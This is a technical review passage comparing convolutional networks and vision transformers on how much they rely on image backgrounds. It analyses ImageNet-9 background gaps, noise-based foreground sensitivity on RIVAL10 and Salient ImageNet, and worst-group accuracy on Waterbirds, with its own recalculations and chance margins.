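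An average over many backgrounds can hide large differences between objects. Li tested another group of 20 classifiers on objects against real backgrounds and on the same objects against plain grey. Compared with grey, accuracy on aeroplanes fell by 51 points when they were in front of buildings but only 4 when they were in front of clouds. Accuracy on dogs changed by at most about 2 points on any of the eight backgrounds.

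BG-Gap also counts all extra errors alike. A network that labels a dog on a coral reef "fish" is probably relying on the background, but the label "primate" may simply result from the unfamiliar combination of object and background. *DECAF* (You, 2026) separates these cases by recording whether the prediction switches to the class of the new background. *ImageNet-BG* (Piekarek and Szyc, 2025) instead tests networks on objects placed over scenes and textures from other datasets and over white, black or random-noise backgrounds.

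Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate networks generally had smaller gaps. Among five CNNs trained on ImageNet, the gap ranged from 6.0 points for ResNet-50 to 13.6 for a small MobileNet, the least accurate of the five. A ResNet-50 trained only on images from the nine groups had a gap of 14.3 points, more than twice that of the ImageNet-trained version. The researchers couldn't fully explain this difference. Finer class labels reduced the gap by only 2.3 points in a separate experiment, and more images of the same classes barely changed it.

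### A more accurate ViT with a larger gap

Paul and Chen also tested the two networks from their masking test, ViT-L/16 and BiT-R101x3, on ImageNet-9. BiT-R101x3 is a 101-layer BiT with three times the usual number of channels. The ResNet-50 scores come from earlier work.

| Network | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 96.67 | 88.49 | 81.68 | 6.81 |
| ResNet-50 | 95.6 | 86.2 | 78.9 | 7.3 |
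| BiT-R101x3 | 94.32 | 81.19 | 76.62 | 4.57 |

The ViT was 7.3 points more accurate than BiT on same-class backgrounds and 5.1 points more accurate on random ones, but its BG-Gap was 2.24 points larger. Paul and Chen concluded that ViT was more robust to background changes. Their accuracy figures support this, but BiT did better on BG-Gap, which they describe as measuring the impact of background correlations.

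ViT recognised more of the pasted objects than BiT whatever the background, which is compatible with its accuracy falling further when a random-class background replaced a same-class one. Most of BiT's drop came earlier, between Original and Mixed-Same, where it lost 13.1 points and ViT lost 8.2. This may have kept BiT's gap between same-class and random-class backgrounds small, because an object it already misclassified on a same-class background couldn't add to the gap.

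The ResNet-50 row suggests a problem with the BiT result. BiT-R101x3 has about 15 times as many weights as ResNet-50 and is normally far more accurate on ImageNet, yet it scored lower on all three sets. On a harder ImageNet-9 challenge, which Paul and Chen describe as detecting whether an object is vulnerable to a background change, ResNet-50 scored 22.3%, ViT 20.02% and BiT 3.78%. They suspect that ViT fell behind ResNet-50 because cutting images into patches limits its use of local structure, but they didn't test this.

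### Thirteen models with the same pretraining data

Pinto and colleagues tested a wider variety of models, all of which they list as pretrained on ImageNet-21k. They objected to studies that force the same training recipe on both families, so they kept each model's own. The table gives the range within each family.

| Family | Models | ImageNet-1k accuracy | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
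| BiT | 6 | 74.03–78.20 | 80.05–85.14 | 75.09–80.22 | 4.52–7.00 |
| ViT | 2 | 78.01–84.38 | 92.35–94.05 | 88.00–90.05 | 4.00–4.34 |
| Swin | 2 | 84.71–85.83 | 90.94–92.99 | 86.47–88.47 | 4.47–4.52 |
| ConvNeXt | 3 | 85.53–86.58 | 93.95–95.23 | 90.42–92.30 | 2.93–3.56 |

CNNs have both the smallest and the largest gaps, with the four transformers in between. All three ConvNeXt models have smaller gaps than every transformer, so a network doesn't need self-attention to have a small BG-Gap. Pinto and colleagues drew a similar conclusion, noting that some large BiT models had gaps close to those of ViT-B/16 and Swin. ConvNeXt's higher ImageNet accuracy may partly explain its smaller gaps.

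Chen and colleagues added results for RepLKNet-31B, the CNN with very large filters. It scored 97.3% on Original, 92.3% on Mixed-Same and 88.2% on Mixed-Rand. They compared the 4.1-point gap between the last two scores with gaps of 6.8 for ViT-L/16 and 4.6 for BiT, and concluded that large-filter CNNs are less sensitive to background changes.

However, the figures for BiT, ResNet-50 and ViT-L/16 match Paul and Chen's after rounding, so they were probably copied, not measured again. If so, RepLKNet's lead over ViT may come partly from a different test procedure. RepLKNet has no advantage over Pinto and colleagues' ViT-L/16, which had a gap of 4.0 and scored 90.05% on random backgrounds. Still, RepLKNet's results, like ConvNeXt's, show that a CNN can match transformers on this test.

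### Different ways to calculate the loss

BG-Gap subtracts one percentage from another, but there are other reasonable ways to express the harm from a changed background. The next table applies four calculations to the largest ViT, Swin and ConvNeXt in Pinto and colleagues' study and to BiT-R101x3. For ViT-L/16, for example:

- The gap is 94.05 − 90.05 = 4.00 points.
- As a share of same-class accuracy, it is 4.00 / 94.05 = 4.3%.
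- The full fall from Original to Mixed-Rand is 98.02 − 90.05 = 7.97 points.
- Errors rise from 5.95% of images to 9.95%, an increase of 67%.

| Network | BG-Gap | Gap as share of same-class accuracy | Fall from Original to Mixed-Rand | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-XL | 2.93 | 3.1% | 6.19 | 61% |
| ViT-L/16 | 4.00 | 4.3% | 7.97 | 67% |
| Swin-L | 4.52 | 4.9% | 9.55 | 64% |
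| BiT-R101x3 | 4.52 | 5.6% | 17.65 | 24% |

The first three columns give almost the same ranking, with ConvNeXt-XL ahead of ViT-L/16 and Swin-L. BiT ties with Swin-L on BG-Gap, but its total drop is nearly twice as large because it lost 13.1 points on Mixed-Same, while Swin-L lost 5.0.

BiT looks best when the loss is expressed as an increase in errors, because it already misclassified 18.8% of the objects on same-class backgrounds and a further 4.5 points is a small addition. ConvNeXt-XL stays ahead of both transformers on all four calculations, but BiT's rank depends on which one is used.

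Paul and Chen's figures also favour different models depending on the measure. BiT loses less accuracy when random backgrounds replace same-class ones (5.6% of its same-class accuracy, against 7.7% for ViT-L/16), but ViT-L/16 loses less when the comparison starts from the original images (15.0 points, against 17.7 for BiT). Their conclusion therefore depends on whether the effects of pasting and of losing the original scene should count as background reliance.

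### How large a difference has to be

With 4,050 test images, some differences could be due to chance. The published scores confirm the number of images, since each of those in the worked example corresponds to a whole number of correct answers. ViT-L/16's 94.05%, for instance, is 3,809 out of 4,050. For an accuracy p measured on n images, the standard error, a measure of typical chance variation, is

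$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This gives standard errors of 0.37 points for ViT-L/16 on Mixed-Same and 0.47 on Mixed-Rand. If the two sets contained unrelated objects, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.37² + 0.47²) = 0.60 points.

The sets actually contain the same objects, which usually makes the gap more precise. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), for example, matches the images from the two sets by object. Let b be the share of objects that a network recognises only on the same-class background, and c the share it recognises only on the random one. The gap is b − c, and its standard error is

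$$\sqrt{\frac{(b+c)-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The studies report b − c but not b and c separately. The error is smallest when c is zero, which would give 0.31 points for ViT-L/16. The true value is therefore probably between 0.31 and 0.60.

The next table shows how large a difference between two gaps must be to exceed chance at the usual 95% level, as estimated from these two extremes.

| Comparison | Difference in BG-Gap | Smallest margin | Largest margin |
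|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 and BiT-R101x3, Paul and Chen | 2.24 | 1.01 | 2.35 |
| ViT-L/16 and BiT-R101x3, Pinto and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.88 | 2.13 |
| ViT-L/16 and ConvNeXt-XL, Pinto and colleagues | 1.07 | 0.80 | 1.58 |
| Swin-L and ConvNeXt-XL, Pinto and colleagues | 1.59 | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| ViT-L/16 in the two studies | 2.81 | 0.98 | 1.94 |

Only the disagreement between the two studies over ViT-L/16 exceeds the largest margin. The difference between ViT-L/16 and BiT in Pinto and colleagues' data is too small to count under either assumption. The other three differences fall between the margins, so they are suggestive but uncertain.

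These margins are calculated as if the two networks' errors were unrelated. Both networks were tested on the same images, so the real margins may be somewhat narrower. The margins cover only the choice of test images, though, and a second ViT-L/16 trained from a different random start could have a different gap.

ConvNeXt-XL's accuracy on random backgrounds was 2.25 points higher than ViT-L/16's, well above the margin of about 1.2 points. The evidence that ConvNeXt-XL recognises more objects on these backgrounds is therefore stronger than the evidence that it has a smaller BG-Gap.

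### Why ViT-L/16 has two different results

ViT-L/16 had a gap of 6.81 points in Paul and Chen's study and 4.00 points in Pinto and colleagues'. On random backgrounds, it scored 81.68% in the first study and 90.05% in the second, a difference of 339 correctly classified images.

The two studies' ViT scores may differ because they used different checkpoints (saved sets of trained weights) or prepared images for the ViT differently. The test images are unlikely to be the cause. For BiT-R101x3, the studies report identical scores on Original and Mixed-Same, and their Mixed-Rand scores differ by only two images out of 4,050, so they almost certainly used the same images and scoring, and probably the same trained BiT.

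Preprocessing means resizing and cropping each image and rescaling its colour values before the network receives it. In their supplement, Pinto and colleagues tried two preprocessing methods on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and ViT-L/16's accuracy changed only from 84.38% to 84.33%. Paul and Chen's ViT-L/16 scored 83% on the unmodified photographs in their masking test, so it had no obvious preprocessing fault either.

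A different checkpoint is the more likely explanation. Paul and Chen used the publicly available ViT models and noted that later versions had stronger regularisation, which they didn't study. Pinto and colleagues took their models from timm, a public library of trained image networks, and its ViT-L/16 may have been one of these later versions. Neither group tested the other's checkpoint, so this is a guess. If it is right, training can change the gap of a single architecture by 2.81 points, more than the 1.07-point difference between ViT-L/16 and ConvNeXt-XL.

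The smaller ViT may also have had less pretraining than reported. Pinto and colleagues list this ViT-B/16 as pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but its ImageNet accuracy was only 78.01%, and a version fine-tuned at 384 pixels reached 79.43%. Both scores are closer to the published accuracy of a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-1k alone than to that of one pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

### How preprocessing lowered BiT's scores

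Preprocessing had little effect on ViT, Swin and ConvNeXt but a large effect on BiT. For their main results, Pinto and colleagues resized every image to 256×256 pixels, cropped it to the central 224×224 pixels and rescaled the colours in the same way for all models. They wanted a single procedure for every network and feared that tuning it for each model would overfit the test set. BiT improved sharply with the model-specific settings recommended by the timm library.

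| Network | Standard preprocessing | timm's recommended settings |
|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 | 74.03 | 80.05 |
| BiT-R101x3 | 78.20 | 84.19 |
| BiT-R152x4 | 78.16 | 84.49 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 86.58 | 86.58 |
| ViT-L/16 | 84.38 | 84.33 |
| Swin-L | 85.83 | 85.95 |

All six BiT models gained 5.7 to 6.3 points. Using one procedure for all models therefore put BiT at a disadvantage, even though it was meant to make the comparison fair.

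Paul and Chen's BiT probably had the same problem. Its ImageNet-9 scores are almost identical to those under standard preprocessing, and it started their masking test at a suspiciously low 79%, close to the 78.20% in the table. That problem would explain why such a large network did worse than ResNet-50.

The effect can be larger on difficult images. ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because ResNets misclassify them. On this set, BiT-R101x3 scored 27.11% with standard preprocessing and 53.12% with timm's settings, while ViT-L/16 scored 47.08% and 46.36%. The change in preprocessing reversed the ranking of the two networks.

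Pinto and colleagues reported no ImageNet-9 results with timm's settings. Those settings would probably help BiT classify more pasted objects correctly, but they could widen or narrow its BG-Gap. The gap would narrow only if they corrected more errors on random backgrounds than on same-class ones. The published BiT results are therefore weak evidence about how CNNs with small filters compare with transformers.

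### Newer models

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) list more recent ImageNet-9 scores for vision transformers and convolutional networks in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*. DINOv2 is a vision transformer pretrained without labels, and iFAM is the researchers' own two-stage transformer.

| Network | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-Gap |
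|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, supervised | 97.3 | 92.1 | 87.4 | 4.7 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 97.9 | 92.4 | 87.9 | 4.6 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 98.1 | 93.1 | 87.1 | 6.0 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 98.3 | 95.5 | 90.2 | 5.3 |
| iFAM ViT-B | 97.5 | 93.5 | 91.1 | 2.4 |

ResNet-152 and the supervised ViT-B score almost the same on every measure of background change. This is better evidence than the BiT results that a CNN with small filters can match a transformer, because ResNet-152 shows no sign of BiT's preprocessing problem. Its Mixed-Same accuracy is about 11 points higher than BiT-R101x3's. Newer training methods may have helped CNNs. Aniraj and colleagues list 84.6% accuracy on random backgrounds for ResNet-50, compared with 76.3% in Xiao and colleagues' study.

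DINOv2 has a larger gap than the supervised ViT-B despite its high accuracy on Original, so higher accuracy doesn't always mean a smaller gap. iFAM achieves its small gap by restricting which parts of the image the transformer can use. Its first stage processes the whole image and selects the regions it predicts are relevant. The second stage sets the attention weights for patches outside those regions to zero and classifies the image from the remaining patches. The supervised ViT-B, which uses ordinary self-attention without this restriction, has almost twice iFAM's gap.

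Vision transformers can also have much larger gaps. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) tests ViT-B/16 image encoders trained on the same image-text dataset. The researchers kept each encoder fixed and trained only a final layer on ImageNet-9's original photographs. The best encoder scored 91.01% on Mixed-Same and 79.75% on Mixed-Rand, a gap of 11.3 points. This is closer to the 14.3-point gap of the ResNet-50 that Xiao and colleagues trained on the nine groups than to the gap of any supervised transformer above. The gaps of base-size transformers range from 2.4 points for iFAM to 11.3 for this encoder, a wider spread than the one between BiT and ConvNeXt.

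## Adding noise to the object or to the background

Researchers can also test background reliance by adding random noise to only one part of a photograph. Weak noise keeps the scene visible, so this method avoids the large blank areas that masking leaves and the mismatched scenes that pasting creates. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) used this method to compare ResNets with vision transformers.

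### The RIVAL10 test

The researchers built the RIVAL10 dataset from 26,484 ImageNet photographs. They merged 20 ImageNet classes in pairs to make ten: truck, car, plane, ship, cat, dog, equine, deer, frog and bird. Hired annotators outlined the object in every photograph, so the noise follows the object's shape instead of a box around it. About 5,300 of the photographs form the test set.

The networks were originally trained on different tasks, so Moayeri and colleagues adapted them all to the same ten-class task. They removed each network's final layer, froze the remaining weights and trained a new linear layer on the ten classes. A linear layer scores each class by a weighted sum of the network's existing features and can't create new features. Every network then classified more than 90% of the unmodified test photographs correctly. ResNet-50 scored 99.1%, the small ViT 99.0% and the small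 DeiT 99.3%.

The researchers then added a random number to every pixel value in either the object or the background. They drew the numbers from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero and used seven noise levels, with standard deviations from 0.12 to 0.82 on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. They repeated the test ten times for each photograph at each noise level.

### Relative foreground sensitivity

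A simple subtraction of the two accuracies would favour some networks over others. A network that tolerates noise well loses little accuracy wherever the noise falls, so its two scores are always close. Moayeri and colleagues therefore divide the difference by the largest one possible for a network with the same average accuracy. They call the result relative foreground sensitivity (RFS):

$$\mathrm{RFS}=\frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(m,\,1-m)}$$

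Here a_bg is accuracy with noise on the background, a_fg is accuracy with noise on the object, and m is the mean of the two. The score is positive when noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does, and negative when it lowers accuracy less.

Suppose a network's accuracy is 0.80 with a noisy background and 0.60 with a noisy object. The difference is 0.20 and the mean is 0.70. Two accuracies with that mean can differ by at most 0.60, when one is 1.0 and the other is 0.4, so RFS is 0.20 / 0.60 = 0.33. If the accuracies are 0.50 and 0.30, the difference is still 0.20, but the mean is 0.40 and the largest possible difference is 0.80, between 0.8 and 0. RFS is then 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25.

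When the mean is above 0.5, the formula can be rewritten in terms of error rates:

$$\mathrm{RFS}=\frac{e_{fg}-e_{bg}}{e_{fg}+e_{bg}}$$

where e_fg and e_bg are the shares of photographs the network misclassifies with noise on the object and on the background. In the first example these are 0.40 and 0.20, which again gives 0.33. This version makes it clear that RFS is a ratio. A network can have a low RFS because background noise harms it a lot, or because object noise harms it only a little more than background noise does. RFS alone can't show which of two networks loses more accuracy when the background is noisy.

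### ResNets and transformers under noise

Transformers were generally more accurate than ResNets under noise, but at low noise levels their RFS was sometimes lower. Their RFS rose as the noise increased, while the RFS of ResNets stayed mostly flat. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that transformers adapt to corruption by changing how much attention they give to different parts of the image.

Some of the rise in transformers' RFS may have a simpler explanation in the formula, because errors unrelated to the noise pull the score towards zero. This effect is strongest for a robust network under weak noise, and transformers are the more robust family. Suppose a network misclassifies 1% of photographs without any noise and always makes twice as many additional errors when the noise is on the object as when it is on the background. Weak noise might add 0.5 percentage points of error on the object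 and 0.25 on the background, for an RFS of (1.5 − 1.25) / (1.5 + 1.25) = 0.09. Strong noise might add 20 and 10 points, for an RFS of (21 − 11) / (21 + 11) = 0.31. The score more than triples, although the network's relative response to the two regions hasn't changed.

Training made a large difference within a single model family. ResNets with adversarial training, which uses images altered to provoke errors, had the lowest RFS of all. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect this, showing that adversarial training makes a simple linear model rely more on features that merely accompany the right answer. The result holds when the total squared change to the image is limited, as it was in training the ResNets in the RIVAL10 test.

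Contrastive training also lowered RFS in both families. It teaches a network to produce similar outputs for two versions of one image, as in SimCLR, or for an image and its caption, as in CLIP. The only contrastive transformers in the study were CLIP models, so the result for transformers may be specific to training with captions.

The object's class also had a strong effect. When classifying ships, networks of similar size were often more sensitive to noise on the background than to noise on the ship. Moayeri and colleagues name cats as a second class with this pattern in their text, but birds in a figure caption. Their example images support the caption, since maps of the regions important to the networks highlight water for ships and branches for birds. ViTs had a high RFS for every class, including ships, while DeiTs had mixed results. An average RFS therefore depends on which classes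 a dataset contains.

### ViT and DeiT

DeiTs had a much lower RFS than ViTs. The two share an architecture, so self-attention can't explain the difference. The ViTs were trained on ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet-1k, while the DeiTs were trained only on ImageNet-1k, with heavy augmentation.

Moayeri and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from augmentation, which can sometimes hide the object but keep its label. But the supplement to *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* treats the same comparison as a test of the larger pretraining set. More photographs could also raise RFS, for example by showing each kind of object in more places. The data and the augmentation changed together, so the study can't show which caused the gap. A fair comparison with CNNs has to match both.

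The ViTs may also have been trained with strong augmentation. In *How to train your ViT?*, Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) trained ViTs of many sizes on ImageNet-21k with varying amounts of augmentation and regularisation. The tiny and small ViTs in the RIVAL10 test probably come from this work, because the original ViT models started at the base size. Steiner and colleagues also found that augmentation, regularisation and extra computation together could help as much as about ten times more training data. Two ViTs trained very differently can therefore reach similar accuracy, but their RFS may differ.

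ViTs with 32-pixel patches had a lower average RFS than those with 16-pixel patches. Larger patches reduce the number of tokens from 196 to 49, and a higher proportion of those tokens contain both object and background. Noise on either region then disturbs the same tokens, which would make accuracy under object noise and accuracy under background noise more alike and bring RFS closer to zero. Moayeri and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

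### Gray backgrounds

In a separate test, the researchers replaced the whole background with uniform gray. Adversarially trained ResNets and the SimCLR network lost the most accuracy, while transformers did well. The losses might only have meant that the linear layer was unsuited to images with gray backgrounds, so the researchers trained new linear layers on these images, for twice as many passes through the data. Only the transformers' features allowed the new layers to classify the images accurately. The gray background had evidently changed the other networks' features so much that no linear layer could separate the ten classes as well as before.

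This result suggests that a transformer's features preserve information about the object when the background is removed. It doesn't show that transformers ignore the background when it is present. A large uniform area can disturb a CNN by itself, as the masking tests showed, so the gray fill may partly explain the result.

A later, broader test showed no such split between the families. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) cut objects out of ImageNet validation photographs and placed them on black, white or noise backgrounds. Across 35 models, including CNNs and vision transformers, accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 points compared with the original photographs, and the pattern was consistent. This test used ImageNet's 1,000 classes instead of ten and kept the models' original final layers, so the two tests aren't directly comparable. Still, the advantage of transformers on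 gray backgrounds may not extend to ordinary classification.

Bersch and colleagues also removed the object and filled the hole with plausible background. The true class was among the top five predictions for up to about 40% of these images. The highest scores came from ConvNeXt and BEiT, a vision transformer pretrained by predicting hidden patches. Most other CNNs scored lower. A modern CNN can therefore classify images from the background alone as well as a transformer can.

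### Saliency maps

A saliency map estimates how much each part of an image contributed to a prediction. Moayeri and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which weights a network's internal feature maps by how strongly each one affects the score of the predicted class. They kept the pixels with a saliency of at least half the maximum and measured how well this area overlapped with the object's outline.

The average overlap was similar across models, despite large differences in RFS. Four other measures of alignment in the supplement don't consistently separate the families either. CLIP transformers scored low throughout and ViTs were often below average, but DeiTs and adversarially trained ResNets aligned well with the object despite low RFS. A model whose map is centred on the object can therefore still be sensitive to background noise.

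Grad-CAM may also work differently on CNNs and transformers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 methods for producing maps like Grad-CAM's on eight networks. It reports that the ranking of the methods changes between CNNs and transformers, and that some methods based on class activation maps become much less stable on transformers with global attention. Grad-CAM remains a good choice for locating objects with ViT, but equal overlap scores for a ResNet and a ViT needn't mean that they use the object equally.

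*XAI-Units* (2025) did find a difference in saliency maps, using a small CNN and a small ViT trained on artificial images of shapes whose backgrounds gave no clue to the label. More than 90% of the CNN's saliency fell inside the shape, compared with about 70% of the ViT's. The paper suggests this is because the ViT lacks a built-in preference for nearby pixels. These networks had only 1 million and 2 million weights and no pretraining, so the result is weak evidence about the large pretrained models in the RIVAL10 test.

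### A larger test that includes Swin

RIVAL10 is a limited comparison of the two families. Its CNNs are all ResNets, and the supplement's full list of models contains no ConvNeXt or Swin. The networks had also been trained on most of the photographs. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, so at most 1,000 of RIVAL10's 26,484 photographs could be from outside the ImageNet training set. The choice of noise is less of a concern. Adding equal noise to every pixel disturbs a large region more in total than a small one, but the results were almost the same when the researchers fixed the total amount of noise instead.

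*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) applies the same formula to 42 models, including Swin, and calls it relative core sensitivity (RCS). The test uses 985 ImageNet classes, and most models need no new final layer. Transformers averaged 0.23 and CNNs 0.41, so noise on the object did relatively more harm to the CNNs. The families overlap, since Inception-V4, a CNN, scored 0.28 and the small ViT scored 0.31.

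The table shows results for some of these models at a noise level of 0.25. The last column is a new calculation that applies the error-rate formula only to the errors that noise adds to those the network already made on unmodified photographs.

| Network | Unmodified accuracy | Noise on background | Noise on object | RCS | RCS from added errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.22 | 84.47 | 57.59 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
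| ViT-S/16 | 87.59 | 79.24 | 60.43 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| ViT-B/16 | 88.68 | 83.51 | 71.45 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| DeiT-S | 93.06 | 91.44 | 87.06 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| DeiT-B | 95.76 | 94.62 | 91.61 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Swin-T | 92.19 | 91.45 | 86.33 | 0.23 | 0.78 |

ResNet-50 lost 7.8 points with noise on the background, but DeiT-S lost only 1.6. DeiT-S has the lower RCS because it also lost few points with noise on the object, so its low score doesn't mean that it needs a clean background more than ResNet-50 does.

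Existing errors widen the gap as well. DeiT-S misclassified 6.9% of photographs before any noise was added, which is more than half its error rate even with a noisy object. Without those errors, the gap between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S shrinks from 0.26 to 0.05, and Swin-T moves ahead of ResNet-50. The gap between ViT and DeiT also reverses for both sizes in the table. This correction is rough, because four of the CNNs in the full list scored higher with noisy backgrounds than on unmodified photographs, which casts doubt on some of the unmodified scores. The correction matters less for RIVAL10, where the ViTs and DeiTs at these sizes misclassified about 1% of unmodified photographs or fewer, so the gap between them on that dataset needs another explanation.

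The masks may favour CNNs too. The researchers took them from the internal activations of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, after annotators judged which of its features belonged to the object. The masks therefore cover the parts of the object that a ResNet uses. If a transformer recognises a dog by its legs and the mask covers only the head, noise on the legs counts as noise on the background. The researchers enlarged the masks to cover more of the object, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. The test photographs also all come from ImageNet's training set, since the dataset's training and test parts together contain 1,281,167 photographs, exactly the size of that set.

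Some of the study's comparisons hold the training method fixed. With DINO, which uses no labels, the small ViT and ResNet-50 both scored 0.34. With MoCo-v3, another label-free method, they scored 0.34 and 0.28 respectively. CLIP models still followed the overall pattern, averaging 0.13 for transformers and 0.25 for ResNets. Self-supervised training lowered the average for ResNets by 0.15 but raised it for transformers by 0.10. The researchers suggest that heavy augmentation in the DeiT recipe, which Swin also follows, may damage the object during training and increase sensitivity to the background. They stress that this needs further experiments.

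### Small objects and unseen photographs

*Hard ImageNet*, by Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, covers 15 classes in which the surroundings are strong clues to the label, such as hockey puck, ski and snorkel. The objects are smaller and less central than those in RIVAL10. The researchers tested the small DeiT and ResNet-50, again with frozen weights and a new final layer, on 750 photographs from ImageNet's validation set rather than its training set.

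| Measure | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unmodified | 96.79 | 94.25 |
| Accuracy, object gray | 84.22 | 75.94 |
| Accuracy, bounding box gray | 80.48 | 69.39 |
| Accuracy, bounding box filled with nearby background | 81.15 | 67.38 |
| RFS, noise level 0.25 | −0.19 | −0.18 |
| RFS, noise level 0.5 | −0.35 | −0.27 |

Both networks had a negative RFS, so noise on the background did more harm than noise on the object. Their scores were almost equal at the weaker noise level, and DeiT's was lower at the stronger one. DeiT also kept more accuracy when the object was missing, especially when nearby background rather than gray filled the gap. This agrees with the masking tests, in which ViTs classified images from the background alone better than older CNNs did.

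DeiT's RFS became more negative as noise increased, which also counts against the idea that transformers shift towards the object under stronger noise. Existing errors could explain this trend too, because they pull RFS towards zero at low noise, whether the score is positive or negative.

The same frozen features can produce quite different RFS scores, depending on how researchers train the final layer. Moayeri, Singla and Feizi retrained only this layer, adding noise to backgrounds and penalizing sensitivity to them. At the weaker noise level, DeiT's RFS rose from −0.19 to 0.02, and ResNet-50's from −0.18 to −0.08. Some of this gain may come from familiarity with the noise, since accuracy with the object grayed out barely changed for ResNet-50 and fell by only about 3 points for DeiT.

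## Training on images whose background predicts the label

Most of the tests so far used networks trained on ImageNet, where nobody controlled how well each background predicts the label. Researchers can instead build a training set in which the background predicts the label to a known degree. A link like this, which holds in the training images but not in general, is called a spurious correlation. Researchers train both kinds of network on this set and test them on images that break the link. The errors suggest which cue each network learned.

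### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced Waterbirds, the standard dataset of this kind, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, and pasted them onto scenes of land or water. The network has to classify each bird as a landbird or a waterbird. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type are on the matching background. In the test set, each type appears equally often on both backgrounds.

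The last column of the table gives a DeiT's accuracy in each group, as reported in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024).

| Group | Training images | Test images | DeiT accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 99.1 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | 78.7 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | 73.3 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | 98.5 |

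Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four group accuracies:

$$\mathrm{WGA}=\min_{g}\frac{\text{correct predictions in group }g}{\text{test images in group }g}$$

This DeiT has a worst-group accuracy of 73.3%. A network that used only the background would classify 95% of the training images correctly but would have a worst-group accuracy of zero.

Average accuracy is harder to compare between studies. Some researchers average over the test images, which gives 88.2% for this DeiT. Others, including Sagawa and colleagues, weight each group by its share of the training set, which gives 97.9% for the same predictions.

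Worst-group accuracy doesn't isolate the effect of the background. A network may misclassify a waterbird on land because the species is hard to recognise, or because 77% of the training images show landbirds. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that the dataset also contains some wrong labels. The smallest groups have only 642 test images each, so a difference of up to about 5 percentage points between two networks could be due to chance.

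The position of the birds also matters, because most are near the centre of the image. In *A^2*, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) used only images with off-centre birds to test iFAM, the two-stage transformer with a small BG-Gap on ImageNet-9. Its worst-group accuracy fell by 18.2 points.

Training settings have an even larger effect. Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, had a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% after full training with standard settings, 21.3% with a much stronger penalty on large weights, and only 6.7% with early stopping. The early-stopped network therefore behaved almost as if it used only the background, although the shortage of waterbirds in training probably lowered its score too.

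### ViT and BiT

In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) fine-tuned ViT and BiT models on Waterbirds. They then repeated the test with models pretrained on ImageNet-1k, using DeiT in place of ViT. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k | Pretrained on ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 or DeiT-B/16 | 86.1 | 89.3 | 44.6 |
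| ViT-S/16 or DeiT-S/16 | 21.8 | 85.5 | 46.7 |
| ViT-Ti/16 or DeiT-Ti/16 | 5.6 | 71.7 | 41.8 |
| BiT-R50x3 | 211 | 80.5 | 60.3 |
| BiT-R101x1 | 42.5 | 77.5 | 64.9 |
| BiT-R50x1 | 23.5 | 75.1 | 63.5 |

With ImageNet-21k pretraining, ViT-B/16 beat the best BiT by 8.8 points despite having fewer than half the weights. Its average accuracy was also higher, at 96.8% against 94.9%. ViT-S/16 beat the similarly sized BiT-R50x1 by 10.4 points. With ImageNet-1k pretraining, however, every BiT beat every DeiT by at least 13.6 points.

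Ghosal and colleagues concluded that transformers need large-scale pretraining to be more robust than CNNs, and that with less data they are more likely to overfit to the background. The transformers lost up to 44.7 points, while the BiT models lost 11.6 to 20.2. The reversal shows that self-attention alone doesn't protect a network from learning the background. But the transformers' drop can't be due to data alone, because DeiT and ViT also differ in augmentation.

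A second test measured the background's effect more directly by placing each bird on both a land and a water scene and counting how often a correct prediction stayed the same. This consistency was 93.9% for ViT-B/16 and 92.9% for BiT-R50x3, a much smaller difference than in worst-group accuracy. However, the test used 11,788 pairs, the total number of photographs in CUB, so it must have included birds from the training set. Both networks probably recognise those birds on any background, which would narrow the gap.

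ViT had a much clearer advantage on empty scenes. Ghosal and colleagues tested the fine-tuned networks on land and water scenes without a bird and checked whether a confidence score could separate these scenes from bird images. A randomly chosen bird image scored higher than a randomly chosen empty scene 91.0% of the time for ViT-B/16 but only 59.0% for BiT-R50x3 (chance is 50%). BiT was therefore often as confident on a background alone as on an image with a bird.

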